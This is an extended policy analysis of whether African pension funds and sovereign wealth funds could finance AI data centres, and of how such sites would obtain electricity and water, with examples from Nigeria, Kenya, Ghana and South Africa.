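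The Ghanaian analyst Bright Simons (2026), in *Africa's 'idle trillions' are already hard at work*, estimated that only about $300 billion of this money could plausibly move into infrastructure. The near-trillion figure in Africa Briefing's *Africa's public wealth nears historic $1tn* (2025) also overstates what is available for infrastructure, since central banks hold a large part of it.

South Africa holds 70% of the pension money, which leaves about $184 billion for the rest of the continent. Kenya has about $24 billion. Nigeria's funds reached a record 31.32 trillion naira in May 2026, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria's pension fund assets hit record N31.32 trillion* (2026). At 1,400 naira to the dollar, that is about $22 billion, a third less than the $32.6 billion the foundation reported from older data. The funds hold more naira, but they can buy less imported equipment because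 the currency has fallen.

The $1 billion, 20-megawatt AI site in the earlier example would take more than 4% of all pension savings in either Kenya or Nigeria, and few trustees would put that much into one data center.

### Money that governments have already borrowed

Pension funds in Nigeria and Kenya hold more government debt than any other asset, and very little infrastructure. The Nigerian figures below come mainly from the pension regulator PenCom's *Q1 2026 Quarterly Industry Report* (2026), and the Kenyan ones from the Retirement Benefits Authority's *Industry Brief June 2026* (2026).

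| Share of pension assets | Nigeria, March 2026 | Kenya, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National government securities | 58.1% | 46.4% |
| Shares | 19.3% | 14.4% (listed companies only) |
| Infrastructure | About 1% (infrastructure funds) | 0.02% (infrastructure debt) |
| Everything else | About 22% | About 39%, half of it in insurers' guaranteed funds |

Nairametrics' *Pension assets jump to N29.43 trillion in February 2026* (2026) reported that Nigeria's pension assets included 300 billion naira, or about $214 million, in infrastructure funds. That would pay for roughly 4 megawatts of AI data centre capacity or 19 megawatts of ordinary data centre construction.

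Simons gives a much higher figure for the proportion of Nigerian pension assets in government debt, 77% in April 2026, but it appears to include company shares by mistake. Peoples Daily reported 56% in federal securities that month and another 21%, or 6.51 trillion naira, in domestic shares.

The mistake doesn't undermine Simons' main objection, which is that this money is already in use. When a pension fund buys a government bond, the government spends the money on salaries, schools and interest. If the fund buys a data centre instead, the government has to find another lender, raise taxes or spend less. Simons estimates that if Africa's big pension systems moved 10 percentage points of their assets, they would release about $30 billion on paper. Only about $16 billion would be new money for infrastructure, because governments would borrow much of the rest back from the same savers.

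Governments can borrow heavily from domestic lenders. In Kenya, protests forced the government to abandon its 2024 tax increases. It turned to domestic lenders instead, and its outstanding Treasury bonds grew by about 688 billion shillings ($5.3 billion) in nine months.

Sixteen billion dollars is only about 11% of the highest of the usual estimates of Africa's annual infrastructure needs, but it would cover most of what data centres need by 2030. The objection about scale is therefore much stronger for roads and power than for data centres.

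Pension funds could also invest new contributions instead of selling bonds they already hold. Kenyan workers and employers paid in 165 billion shillings in the first half of 2026. Five per cent of a year's contributions at that rate would be about $128 million, enough to build 11 megawatts of ordinary data-centre capacity. The government would lose a small part of its market for new bonds each year, which is easier to manage than a sudden withdrawal.

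### The legal limits are not the main obstacle

In September 2025 Nigeria changed its pension investment rules to move money away from government debt. For the largest fund, where workers' savings go by default, it raised the limit on infrastructure funds from 5% to 20% and cut the limit on federal securities from 70% to 50%, according to Nairametrics' *PenCom's new guidelines* (2025).

In February 2026, PenCom's *Addendum to the Revised Regulations on Investment of Pension Fund Assets* (2026) said that pension managers had underused the new limits and held too much cash because suitable alternative assets, the category that includes infrastructure, were in short supply. The regulator responded by letting them buy more shares, raising that limit from 25% to 33% for the largest fund.

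Kenyan pension schemes may hold up to 10% of their assets in debt that finances approved public-private infrastructure or affordable housing. That limit is hundreds of times what they hold in infrastructure debt. In South Africa, Regulation 28, which governs most private pension funds, has allowed up to 45% in infrastructure since 2023. The government employees' fund follows its own rules, and Simons puts its infrastructure allocation at about 1%. The Africa Finance Corporation's *State of Africa's Infrastructure Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern across the continent, where limits have been loosened but funds barely use them.

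Other rules stop funds from relying too heavily on one company. A Nigerian pension manager cannot hold more than 25% of any one company's instruments, according to theGBJournal's *Key highlights of the revised Pension investment regulation* (2025). A data-centre company selling a bond only to these managers would therefore need at least four buyers.

Trustees also have a legal duty to act for their members, so they cannot buy a data centre just because the country needs one. They must expect a return that justifies the risk. In Nigeria's main scheme, each worker has a personal account, so a bad investment directly reduces their pension.

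Members may also need their money early. In the first three months of 2026, Nigerian savers withdrew 92.7 billion naira towards home purchases, and those who lose their jobs can take out up to 25% of their savings. To meet such requests, a fund can sell a government bond far more easily than a share of a building. The Nairametrics columnist who reviewed the 2025 rules warned about this problem.

But government bonds have also been risky for savers. PenCom lists returns below inflation over the past three years as one of the industry's main risks. Nigerian inflation was 15.38% when it published those figures. A fund whose members retire in 30 years has good reason to want assets that keep up with prices.

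### A building suits a pension fund better than chips

A pension fund needs steady income for decades, in the currency in which it pays pensions. A finished data-centre building with a 15-year lease can provide that. In the United States, real estate investment trusts, which own property and pass most of the income to shareholders, already hold many data centres. One of these trusts, Digital Realty, owns Teraco in South Africa. A power plant with a long contract to sell its electricity suits pension funds for similar reasons.

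The lease has to protect the fund from inflation. At Nigeria's current rate, a rent fixed in naira would lose half its purchasing power in five years. Annual increases linked to prices prevent this loss, provided the tenant's income also keeps up.

AI chips are a poor match for pension funds because they may be useful for only about five years and their owner usually has to buy replacements in dollars. A pension fund that owned them would have to keep reinvesting in a fast-changing market or accept that the income would end long before most of its members retired. The owner in the earlier example could sell the $300 million building to pension funds and lease it back, but would still need other investors for the $700 million of chips and servers.

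Pension funds can also avoid the riskiest stage, when construction may be delayed and the finished building may sit empty for its first years. A development bank or operator could pay for construction, fill the building with customers, then sell it to pension funds and use the proceeds to build another.

Even then, the building has to compete with government bonds. Simons used a standard portfolio model with African conditions, including bond yields above 10%, and found that it put about 85% of a fund's money in government bonds and under 3% in infrastructure. Forcing 15% into infrastructure made severe losses more likely, because many projects depend on the same government as the bonds, through state utilities, regulated prices or government guarantees.

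The model's result depends on the yields and risks Simons chose, and a data centre full of private customers would be less exposed to the state than a toll road or power plant. Still, the model shows a problem with using government as an anchor customer. A long contract with a ministry may reassure a foreign bank, but a pension fund that already holds half its assets in that government's bonds would be adding to its largest risk.

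### What happened to savers in Ghana

In December 2022 Ghana asked holders of its domestic bonds to exchange them for new ones with lower interest and later repayment. It initially included pension funds but exempted them after trade unions threatened to strike. Banks and insurers made the exchange in February 2023.

The exemption lasted only a few months. By August the government had made the pension funds a gentler offer, and they exchanged about 95% of their eligible bonds. A fund received 115 cedis of new bonds for every 100 cedis of old ones, but the interest rate fell from around 19% to about 8.4%. Yearly interest on the original 100 cedis therefore fell from about 19 cedis to less than 10, while prices were rising by around 40% a year.

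Supporters of infrastructure investment can fairly cite Ghana as an argument for diversification. A fund with some of its money in a well-let building would have kept receiving rent as long as the tenants could pay. A ministry short of cash might have stopped paying, and Ghana's banks, the most likely private tenants, lost heavily in the same exchange. Tenants with foreign income or customers in several countries would have offered better protection.

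### Which sovereign funds can invest at home

A sovereign wealth fund's purpose largely determines whether it can pay for a data centre.

| Type of fund | Purpose | Usual investments | Suitable for a data centre at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | Support the budget when oil or mineral income falls | Cash and short-term foreign bonds | No, because the money must be available quickly |
| Savings | Preserve wealth for later generations | Mainly foreign shares and bonds | Rarely |
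| Development | Invest in the national economy | Local companies and infrastructure | Yes |

Savings funds such as Botswana's Pula Fund and Ghana's Heritage Fund invest abroad partly to spread risk. If a country depends on diamond exports and the price collapses, local companies and property will probably lose value too. Investing abroad also makes it harder for ministers to direct the money to favoured projects.

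Most African sovereign wealth is in two funds that could not easily finance a data centre. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation lists $68 billion in the Libyan Investment Authority and $46 billion in Ethiopian Investment Holdings. The UN Security Council froze much of the Libyan money in 2011. The foundation says those sanctions ended in January 2025, but the Security Council only allowed the fund to reinvest idle cash and kept the freeze in place. Ethiopia's fund consists mainly of state companies, such as its airline and its telecoms operator, so it doesn't have $46 billion to spend, but it could use the companies' profits or sell shares in them.

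Algeria has another $16.3 billion in a stabilisation fund. Without these three funds, the foundation's higher total of $148 billion falls to about $18 billion for the rest of the continent, including the savings funds that invest abroad. Five funds opened in 2025, including a national fund in Kenya, but new funds start with little money.

The development funds are the best candidates. The foundation's examples include Morocco's Ithmar Capital, Senegal's FONSIS, which invested in a solar project, and the Ghana Infrastructure Investment Fund. The Nigeria Sovereign Investment Authority runs a fund of each type and keeps their money separate, so its infrastructure fund can invest at home without drawing on the stabilisation fund. This is a sensible model for a government that wants to spend oil income on data centres and keep a reserve for when the oil price falls.

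### The deals so far

Nigeria's infrastructure fund has provided the clearest test. The Nigeria Sovereign Investment Authority backed Kasi Cloud, a Nigerian company that broke ground on a data-centre campus in Lekki, Lagos, in 2022. The announced cost of $250 million was for the whole project, not the fund's stake. In late 2025 the company was still working towards opening the first phase. That is slow, though the delay meant the company had not filled the building with chips that would now be three years old. It is too early to know whether such a site earns a good return.

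Pension funds have mostly invested in data centres indirectly, through shares. South Africa's government employees' pension fund is one of the largest shareholders in the telecoms group MTN, which opened a data centre in Lagos in 2025 at a reported cost of about $235 million. Kenyan pension funds held 139 billion shillings ($1.07 billion) in listed telecoms and technology companies in June 2026. Most of that is presumably in Safaricom, which announced in 2025 that it would spend $500 million on AI infrastructure over three years.

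For savers, buying shares in a telecoms company such as MTN or Safaricom is safer than owning a data centre. If one data centre fails, the company still earns money from phone calls, mobile data and payments. A fund can also sell the shares quickly. The disadvantage for a government is that the company decides where to build and may well choose another country.

Groups of pension funds have started to invest in infrastructure together, which lets them share the cost of examining a project. According to the Mo Ibrahim Foundation, a Kenyan consortium whose 24 members manage $5.2 billion had raised about $113 million since 2020. Its main investments were in affordable housing, student accommodation and a road, not data centres. A South African association committed more than $400 million to infrastructure, about 0.25% of its members' assets.

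Kenyan pension funds have also put 33 billion shillings (about $256 million) into the Africa Finance Corporation itself, which spreads their money across many projects and countries. The AFC wants to attract more African savings, so it has a commercial interest in the case for using them.

### How blended finance could bring pension funds in

Suppose a data-centre building costs $100 million. A development bank provides $20 million and agrees to take the first losses. Pension funds provide the other $80 million by buying bonds, and a guarantor promises to cover half of any loss on those bonds. The table shows what happens if the project fails and investors recover only part of the cost.

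| Amount recovered | Development bank's loss | Guarantor's loss | Pension funds' loss | Pension funds' loss if everyone shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $20 million | None | None | $16 million |
| $60 million | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | $32 million |
| $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $48 million |

If $60 million is recovered, the two forms of protection cut the pension funds' loss from 40% of their investment to 12.5%. But the project still loses $40 million, and public institutions bear $30 million of that. Blended finance therefore makes most sense where a project has benefits that its customers don't pay for, such as safer storage of hospital records. It is hard to justify for a commercial site that private investors would have built anyway.

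The guarantor must also still be able to pay if the project fails. A guarantee from the national government would have given a Ghanaian pension fund little protection in 2023. An international institution, or a local guarantor with strong outside backing, gives better protection.

Nigeria has a guarantor of this kind, InfraCredit, which the sovereign fund set up with the international guarantor GuarantCo. InfraCredit guarantees infrastructure companies' naira bonds, which makes the bonds safer and lets the companies borrow for longer, according to Arbiterz's *Captured Capital*. A data-centre operator could use such a guarantee to finance construction in naira instead of taking a dollar loan. The operator would have to pay a fee, and InfraCredit would first have to judge the data centre's tenants creditworthy.

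Kenya has tried another approach. Cytonn's *Progress of the Retirement Benefits Schemes in Kenya* (2026) reports that the Nairobi exchange listed its first infrastructure fund, which raised 3.5 billion shillings (about $27 million). A UK government programme was one of the main investors and helped create an investment that pension schemes could buy in their own currency. The total raised would pay for only about 2.4 megawatts of ordinary data centre capacity.

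In 2019, Samantha Attridge and Lars Engen of the British think tank ODI found that each dollar from development banks and similar institutions had attracted about 75 cents of private money across developing countries, and only 37 cents in low-income ones. At the lower rate, a $300 million data centre would need about $219 million from public institutions and $81 million from private investors. Data centres may do better than the average project because they can charge customers, but the evidence does not support plans that rely on a little public money attracting several times as much private money in the poorest countries.

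### Is the problem a lack of capital or a lack of projects?

Africa Renewal's *Financing Africa's digital Future* (2026) reports that bankers and officials meeting in Tangier concluded that Africa has capital, but not the right kind. The banker Haytham El Maayergi blamed a shortage of "bankable projects", meaning ones that lenders would finance. Three weeks later, Samaila Zubairu, who heads the AFC, similarly called Africa "capital-rich but system-poor".

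Events in Nigeria and Kenya support this view. Nigerian funds were allowed to invest in infrastructure and had the cash, but found too few suitable investments. Kenyan pension funds increased their holdings of listed company bonds almost tenfold, from 3.8 billion shillings in June 2025 to 36.3 billion in June 2026, when attractive new bonds became available. The Retirement Benefits Authority's *Kenya's Pension Assets rise to Ksh2.81 trillion in 2025* linked the growth in 2025 to bonds backed by infrastructure. These funds were evidently willing to lend for longer-term projects when offered a bond they could understand and trade.

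But "a shortage of bankable projects" can mean two things. Some good projects lack a feasibility study, a clear contract or a suitable bond, which a development bank can pay for. Other projects lack customers, which no financial structure can solve. The half-fitted data centres outside South Africa suggest that this is common. Jantio was therefore right to make pension and sovereign money conditional on predictable revenue.

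UNECA's *African financial institutions call for coordinated financing solutions* (2026) lists currency risk among the obstacles that participants identified. A data centre can avoid borrowing in dollars if a Kenyan pension fund finances it, but it still needs dollars to buy chips.

### Political pressure on savings

The largest danger in calling pension money "untapped" is that a government may force funds to invest it as the state chooses. South Africa's apartheid government required pension funds to keep about half their assets in the debt of the state and its companies, a rule that lasted until 1989. South Africans call these required investments "prescribed assets". Politicians have since proposed bringing them back, but the idea has lost support. According to Simons, the government employees' fund is raising its limit on foreign investment. Its members are already heavily exposed to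 Eskom, the troubled state power company.

Governments can also compel pension funds in milder ways. Namibia requires them to invest part of their money in the country, which Arbiterz presents as a success. Under Nigeria's new rules, managers should consider long-term investment in priority sectors, including any that the regulator names, but they don't have to buy infrastructure. If the regulator named AI, a manager might find it awkward to refuse a weak data-centre project that a minister supported.

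If a data centre serves the whole country but loses money, a compulsory pension investment puts the loss on workers with pension savings, whereas a tax would spread it across the population. Supporters of compulsory investment reply that savers benefit when the country grows, but so do people without pensions, and fewer than one in five older Africans receives a pension.

A finance minister who wants pension funds to invest voluntarily can arrange a bond or property trust for a finished building, with published accounts, private tenants and a guarantor outside the government. If the funds' trustees still refuse to buy it, the minister should consider whether the project may be weak before blaming the trustees for being too cautious.

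## Where would the electricity and water come from?

Most of the electricity would have to come from new power plants, and the Commission wants data centres to help finance them. This can work if the data centre has dependable customers and the plant can also sell to the public grid. Africa's best-known attempt, in Kenya, has stalled. The amount of water a data centre needs depends mainly on its type of cooling, and an operator can avoid most water use by using more electricity.

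### How a data centre can help pay for a power plant

A power plant costs a lot to build before it earns anything, so lenders want to know who will buy its electricity. In much of Africa, the only large buyer is a state utility with old lines and unpaid bills. Energy for Growth Hub (2025) argues that a lack of commercial buyers holds back new plants, and reports that the grid loses 16% of its electricity in Kenya and about 22% in Ghana.

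A data centre runs day and night, which makes it an attractive customer for a power plant. In the 2026 report's executive summary, the Commission calls joint investment in data centres and power generation "an appealing financing option". The data centre signs an offtake agreement to buy the plant's electricity, perhaps for 15 years at an agreed price. It usually has to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. The contract makes the plant's income more certain, so a bank can lend to its owner at lower interest. Other customers may benefit if the plant produces more than the data centre needs or if its new power line also serves nearby towns.

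In its issues paper, the Commission told governments to "require" offtake guarantees for renewable energy in data centres' main power contracts. The ministers only encouraged governments to make such contracts easier to sign.

The guarantee depends on the data centre's own income. Its customers may sign contracts for five years or less, while the power plant's loan runs for 15. If the data centre can't sell its computing capacity, it may be unable to pay for the electricity, and both projects could fail. A grid connection reduces this risk because the plant can look for other buyers.

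### Supplying 20 megawatts day and night

The 20-megawatt AI site in the earlier example draws 24 megawatts with cooling and other equipment. Running at full load for a year, it uses about 210,000 megawatt-hours, as much as 420,000 households that each use 500 kilowatt-hours a year.

Solar panels produce nothing at night, so the site needs far more than 24 megawatts of them. In a sunny place, panels average about 22% of their maximum output over the year. The site uses 576 megawatt-hours a day, of which about 336 must come from batteries if the panels power it directly for ten hours. Allowing for battery losses, the site would need roughly 120 megawatts of panels and 400 megawatt-hours of storage. Even then, it would need the grid or generators during a run of cloudy days.

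If panels cost $0.8 million a megawatt and batteries $160 a kilowatt-hour, this system would cost about $160 million. With a 15-year loan at 10% interest, repayments alone would come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the offtake agreement cut the interest rate to 8%, repayments would fall to 8.9 cents, saving about $2.3 million a year. That saving is useful but small compared with the $185 million a year that the site's chips cost.

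At this size, the plant has little power to spare for anyone else. Another 30 megawatts of panels would cost $24 million and produce enough daytime electricity for about 115,000 households, but someone would still have to pay for the lines to reach them.

Geothermal plants use underground heat and run around the clock. About 27 megawatts of capacity would supply the site, allowing for maintenance. At a typical $4 million a megawatt, that would cost less than the solar power system. But drilling can take years, some wells fail, and Africa's good geothermal sites are mostly along the East African Rift.

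The ministers' renewable energy figures, 10 terawatts (10,000 gigawatts) of solar and 15 gigawatts of geothermal, are for capacity that Africa could add. The continent has built roughly 20 gigawatts of solar, or 0.2% of that potential, and about 1 gigawatt of geothermal, nearly all in Kenya. Governments had procured about 25 gigawatts of renewable capacity by 2024 and private buyers another 11, according to African Energy Chamber figures cited in *Africa's data centre boom triggers shift in power investment priorities* (Aris, 2026). "Procured" means that someone has agreed to buy the output, and some of those plants don't yet exist.

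### The grids today

Mission 300, a programme of the World Bank and the African Development Bank, aims to bring electricity by 2030 to half of the 600 million Africans who lack it. Thirty governments have drawn up national plans for the programme, according to the African Development Bank's *AESTAP Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Conditions vary widely among the main data-centre markets. The prices below are rough figures for large customers in 2024 and 2025.

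| | People with electricity, 2023 | Reliability | Price per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 88% | Blackouts on most days of 2023, far fewer since early 2024 | 11 cents |
| Nigeria | 61% | The national grid collapsed about 12 times in 2024 | 15 cents, for customers promised at least 20 hours a day |
| Kenya | 76% | 8.8 hours of outages a month in late 2023 | 15 cents |
| Egypt | Nearly 100% | Planned summer cuts in 2023 and 2024 | 4 to 5 cents |

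The Kenyan outage figures come from the energy regulator, as reported by Khusoko, and were well above its target of 5 hours a month. If the 20-megawatt site had the same outages and ran diesel generators during them at 35 cents per kilowatt-hour, the fuel would cost less than $1 million a year. With four hours of outages a day, which Nigeria's best tariff allows, it would cost about $12 million. Large sites can often get a better connection than the average customer, but they still have to buy generators.

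At Tangier, Adil El Youssefi of Cassava said that AI sites would not be economically viable without cheaper energy, according to the Commission's newsletter. If electricity cost 15 cents a kilowatt-hour instead of 10, the example site would pay an extra $10.5 million a year. That is a substantial expense, but the site would lose more if it failed to sell another 3% of its computing time.

### What went wrong at Olkaria

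Microsoft and G42's planned data centre at Olkaria, in Kenya's Naivasha geothermal zone, came closest to testing the Commission's idea. President William Ruto said in 2026 that Kenya would have to "shut off power for half the country" to switch it on, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

Ruto's comparison fits only the project's eventual size of 1,000 megawatts, about 46% of Kenya's peak demand of roughly 2,160 megawatts in late 2023. The first phase, at 100 megawatts, would have added less than 5% to that peak. Semafor noted that Ruto was also using the story to justify raising $38 billion for energy and other large projects before an election.

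In the second half of 2023, Kenya's grid operators turned away about 170,000 megawatt-hours of geothermal energy, more than the 105,000 that the 20-megawatt site would use in six months. Khusoko attributes the wasted energy to weak transmission lines and concludes that a data centre at Olkaria would need new ones, but a site beside the geothermal plants should need fewer new lines than one in Nairobi. Timing is a harder problem, because the plants usually have spare power late at night, while a data centre also needs it in the early evening, when households use the most.

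At Olkaria, money seems to have mattered at least as much as electricity. Kenya's Treasury did not approve the funding the technology ministry requested. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's $1 billion Kenya data center stalls over disagreements on power capacity* cites a Bloomberg report that the government would not meet Microsoft's demand for guaranteed annual capacity payments. Under the Commission's plan, a data centre's promise to pay for electricity makes a power plant safe to finance, but the investors in the Olkaria data centre wanted the state to promise payments to them.

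Global Finance calls the project abandoned, but according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*, the government insists that it isn't. Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (September 2026) still described it as stalled. Nxtra's 44-megawatt site near Nairobi went ahead, with a smaller load and clearer demand.

### When a large buyer helps its neighbours

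Aluminium smelters offer better evidence than data centres, because they also use huge amounts of electricity day and night and have done so in Africa for decades. Ghana built the Akosombo dam in the 1960s with the help of foreign loans, which it could get partly because an American-owned smelter had agreed to buy much of the power. The dam still supplies the country, but the smelter paid so little that Ghana renegotiated the contract in 1985 and more than tripled the price.

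In Mozambique, the Mozal smelter needed about 950 megawatts. The utilities of South Africa, Mozambique and Eswatini built high-voltage lines for it that also carry power to Maputo and Eswatini. Mozal's owner later announced that it would stop production in March 2026, when its power contract expired, because it couldn't agree on an affordable new one. The lines remain, but the utilities have to do without their largest customer.

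South African data-centre companies are now financing solar farms far from their buildings. Teraco is developing a 120-megawatt farm, and The Habari Network mentions a 12-megawatt one for Africa Data Centres. The farm's owner feeds power into the national grid, and the data centre draws power elsewhere and pays a fee to use the lines. The farms add to the country's daytime supply, but at night the data centres still depend largely on Eskom's coal plants.

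If a data centre builds a private plant and stays off the grid, other customers gain nothing, and Energy for Growth Hub warns that this could wipe out the benefits to utilities and local businesses. Other customers may even be worse off, since a utility that loses its best customers has to spread the cost of its lines over the rest. Kenyan companies had already built 449.5 megawatts of their own generating capacity by the end of 2023, about 12% of the national total.

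The largest off-grid proposal is a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa by the Greek company Amaco (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). It still needs approval and would run on liquefied natural gas (Wanzala, *Greek firm eyes Sh194 billion smart-power system for AI-data centres*). It wouldn't take electricity from Kenyan homes, but it would depend on a fuel whose price can jump when shipping through the Gulf is disrupted.

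### Keeping the cost off other customers' bills

Data centres are unlikely to overwhelm most of Africa's national grids this decade. The African Energy Chamber expects them to use about 0.7 of Kenya's 19.2 terawatt-hours in 2030, or less than 4%. The strain would be local, because operators tend to build close together and one substation may have to serve several sites.

Achireko's *Are Africa's power grids ready for the AI data centre boom?* reports that data centres used about 22% of Ireland's metered electricity by 2024. Ireland restricted new data centre connections in 2021 and replaced those restrictions in December 2025 with rules that make developers deal with their effect on the grid. Amsterdam has banned new data centres until at least 2030. In the largest American grid region, the independent market monitor attributed to data centres $9.3 billion of the cost of securing enough power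 plants for 2025/26, which customers pay through their bills.

Achireko wants African regulators to set clear rules on who pays before the demand arrives. The main contract terms are:

- The developer pays for its own substation and its share of new lines, with money up front or a bank guarantee.
- The data centre pays for most of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. In Ohio, one utility requires new data centres to pay for at least 85% for up to 12 years.
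- The utility can tell the site to cut its use, or switch to batteries, when the grid is short. Training runs can pause more easily than payment systems.
- The site can add computers only as new generation starts up.

These terms protect households but make a data centre harder to finance, because it has to pay for power before it has customers. A government eager to attract an investor may offer cheap electricity instead, as Ghana did at Akosombo. If the utility sells power for 6 cents per kilowatt-hour when it costs 10 cents to supply, the 20-megawatt site receives a subsidy of about $8.4 million a year, which taxpayers or other customers must cover.

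Timing is another difficulty. Baker McKenzie reports that power agreements for large sites in established markets now involve waits of three to five years. If a data centre has to wait two years for its power plant to open, it can't earn money during that time to repay the loan for its chips.

### What the ministers asked for

In resolution 2026/2, the ministers asked for an assessment of data centres' energy needs, a joint development framework, and guidelines on energy efficiency, environmental impact, data sovereignty and security. The assessment is a sensible first step, since a utility that plans for every announced data centre could build power plants that nobody needs.

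The ministers also called for more investment in regional power pools, in which neighbouring countries connect their grids and trade electricity. A data centre in one country could then buy hydropower from another. This trade has plenty of room to grow, because only about 8% of the electricity in West Africa's pool crosses a border.

Progress has mostly consisted of more frameworks. African Union energy ministers met in Johannesburg in late April 2026 and asked for a continental policy and model laws on planning digital and energy infrastructure together, according to allAfrica's *African Union Stc-T&E Energy Session Charts Bold Path From Policy to Action* (2026). They also approved a ten-year investment plan for cross-border power lines. The Commission's list of follow-up tasks, in its *AU ministerial session backs continental frameworks on transport and energy* (2026), doesn't include the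 assessment of data centres' energy needs, though that work may be proceeding separately.

### Water

The Commission warns in its issues paper that a 1-megawatt data centre can need up to 25.5 million litres of water a year for cooling, enough for "the daily water consumption of roughly 300,000 people". The comparison is easy to misread because it sets a year of cooling against one day of people's water use. At the 85 litres per person a day it implies, 25.5 million litres would last about 820 people for a year. A 20-megawatt site could use as much water as 16,400 people, which would be a serious demand in a dry town but far less than the use of 6 million people that a misreading would suggest.

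The figure of 25.5 million litres a year comes from a trade magazine and is near the top of the range. Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, and each litre carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 1-megawatt site produces 8.76 million kilowatt-hours of heat a year, so removing all of it this way would evaporate about 13 million litres. The operator drains away the rest of the water as minerals build up in it. With better water treatment, the operator can reuse water for longer and reduce the total to about 16 million litres.

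A site can also use almost no water if it has dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air over pipes of warm liquid. The liquid that cools AI chips circulates in a closed loop, so "liquid cooling" doesn't necessarily consume much water. Many recent chips can be cooled with fairly warm liquid, which makes dry cooling practical even in hot places.

But dry cooling usually takes more electricity. If it added 2 megawatts to the 20-megawatt site's load, the operator would pay about $1.75 million a year more at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and save up to 510 million litres of water, which is about $3.40 per thousand litres saved. Where water costs less than that, evaporative cooling is cheaper for the operator, so a government in a dry region may need to require dry cooling or recycled wastewater.

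The power plant may use water as well. South Africa's coal plants consume roughly 1.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, so supplying the 20-megawatt site would take about 290 million litres a year, even if the data centre used dry coolers. Solar panels need only a little water for cleaning. In June 2026 the UN urged AI companies to disclose the environmental impact of their data centres (Whitehead, 2026, *UN Urges AI Firms to Disclose Data Centre Environmental Costs*). African regulators could make this disclosure a condition of a grid connection and have it cover water used at both the power plant and the data centre.
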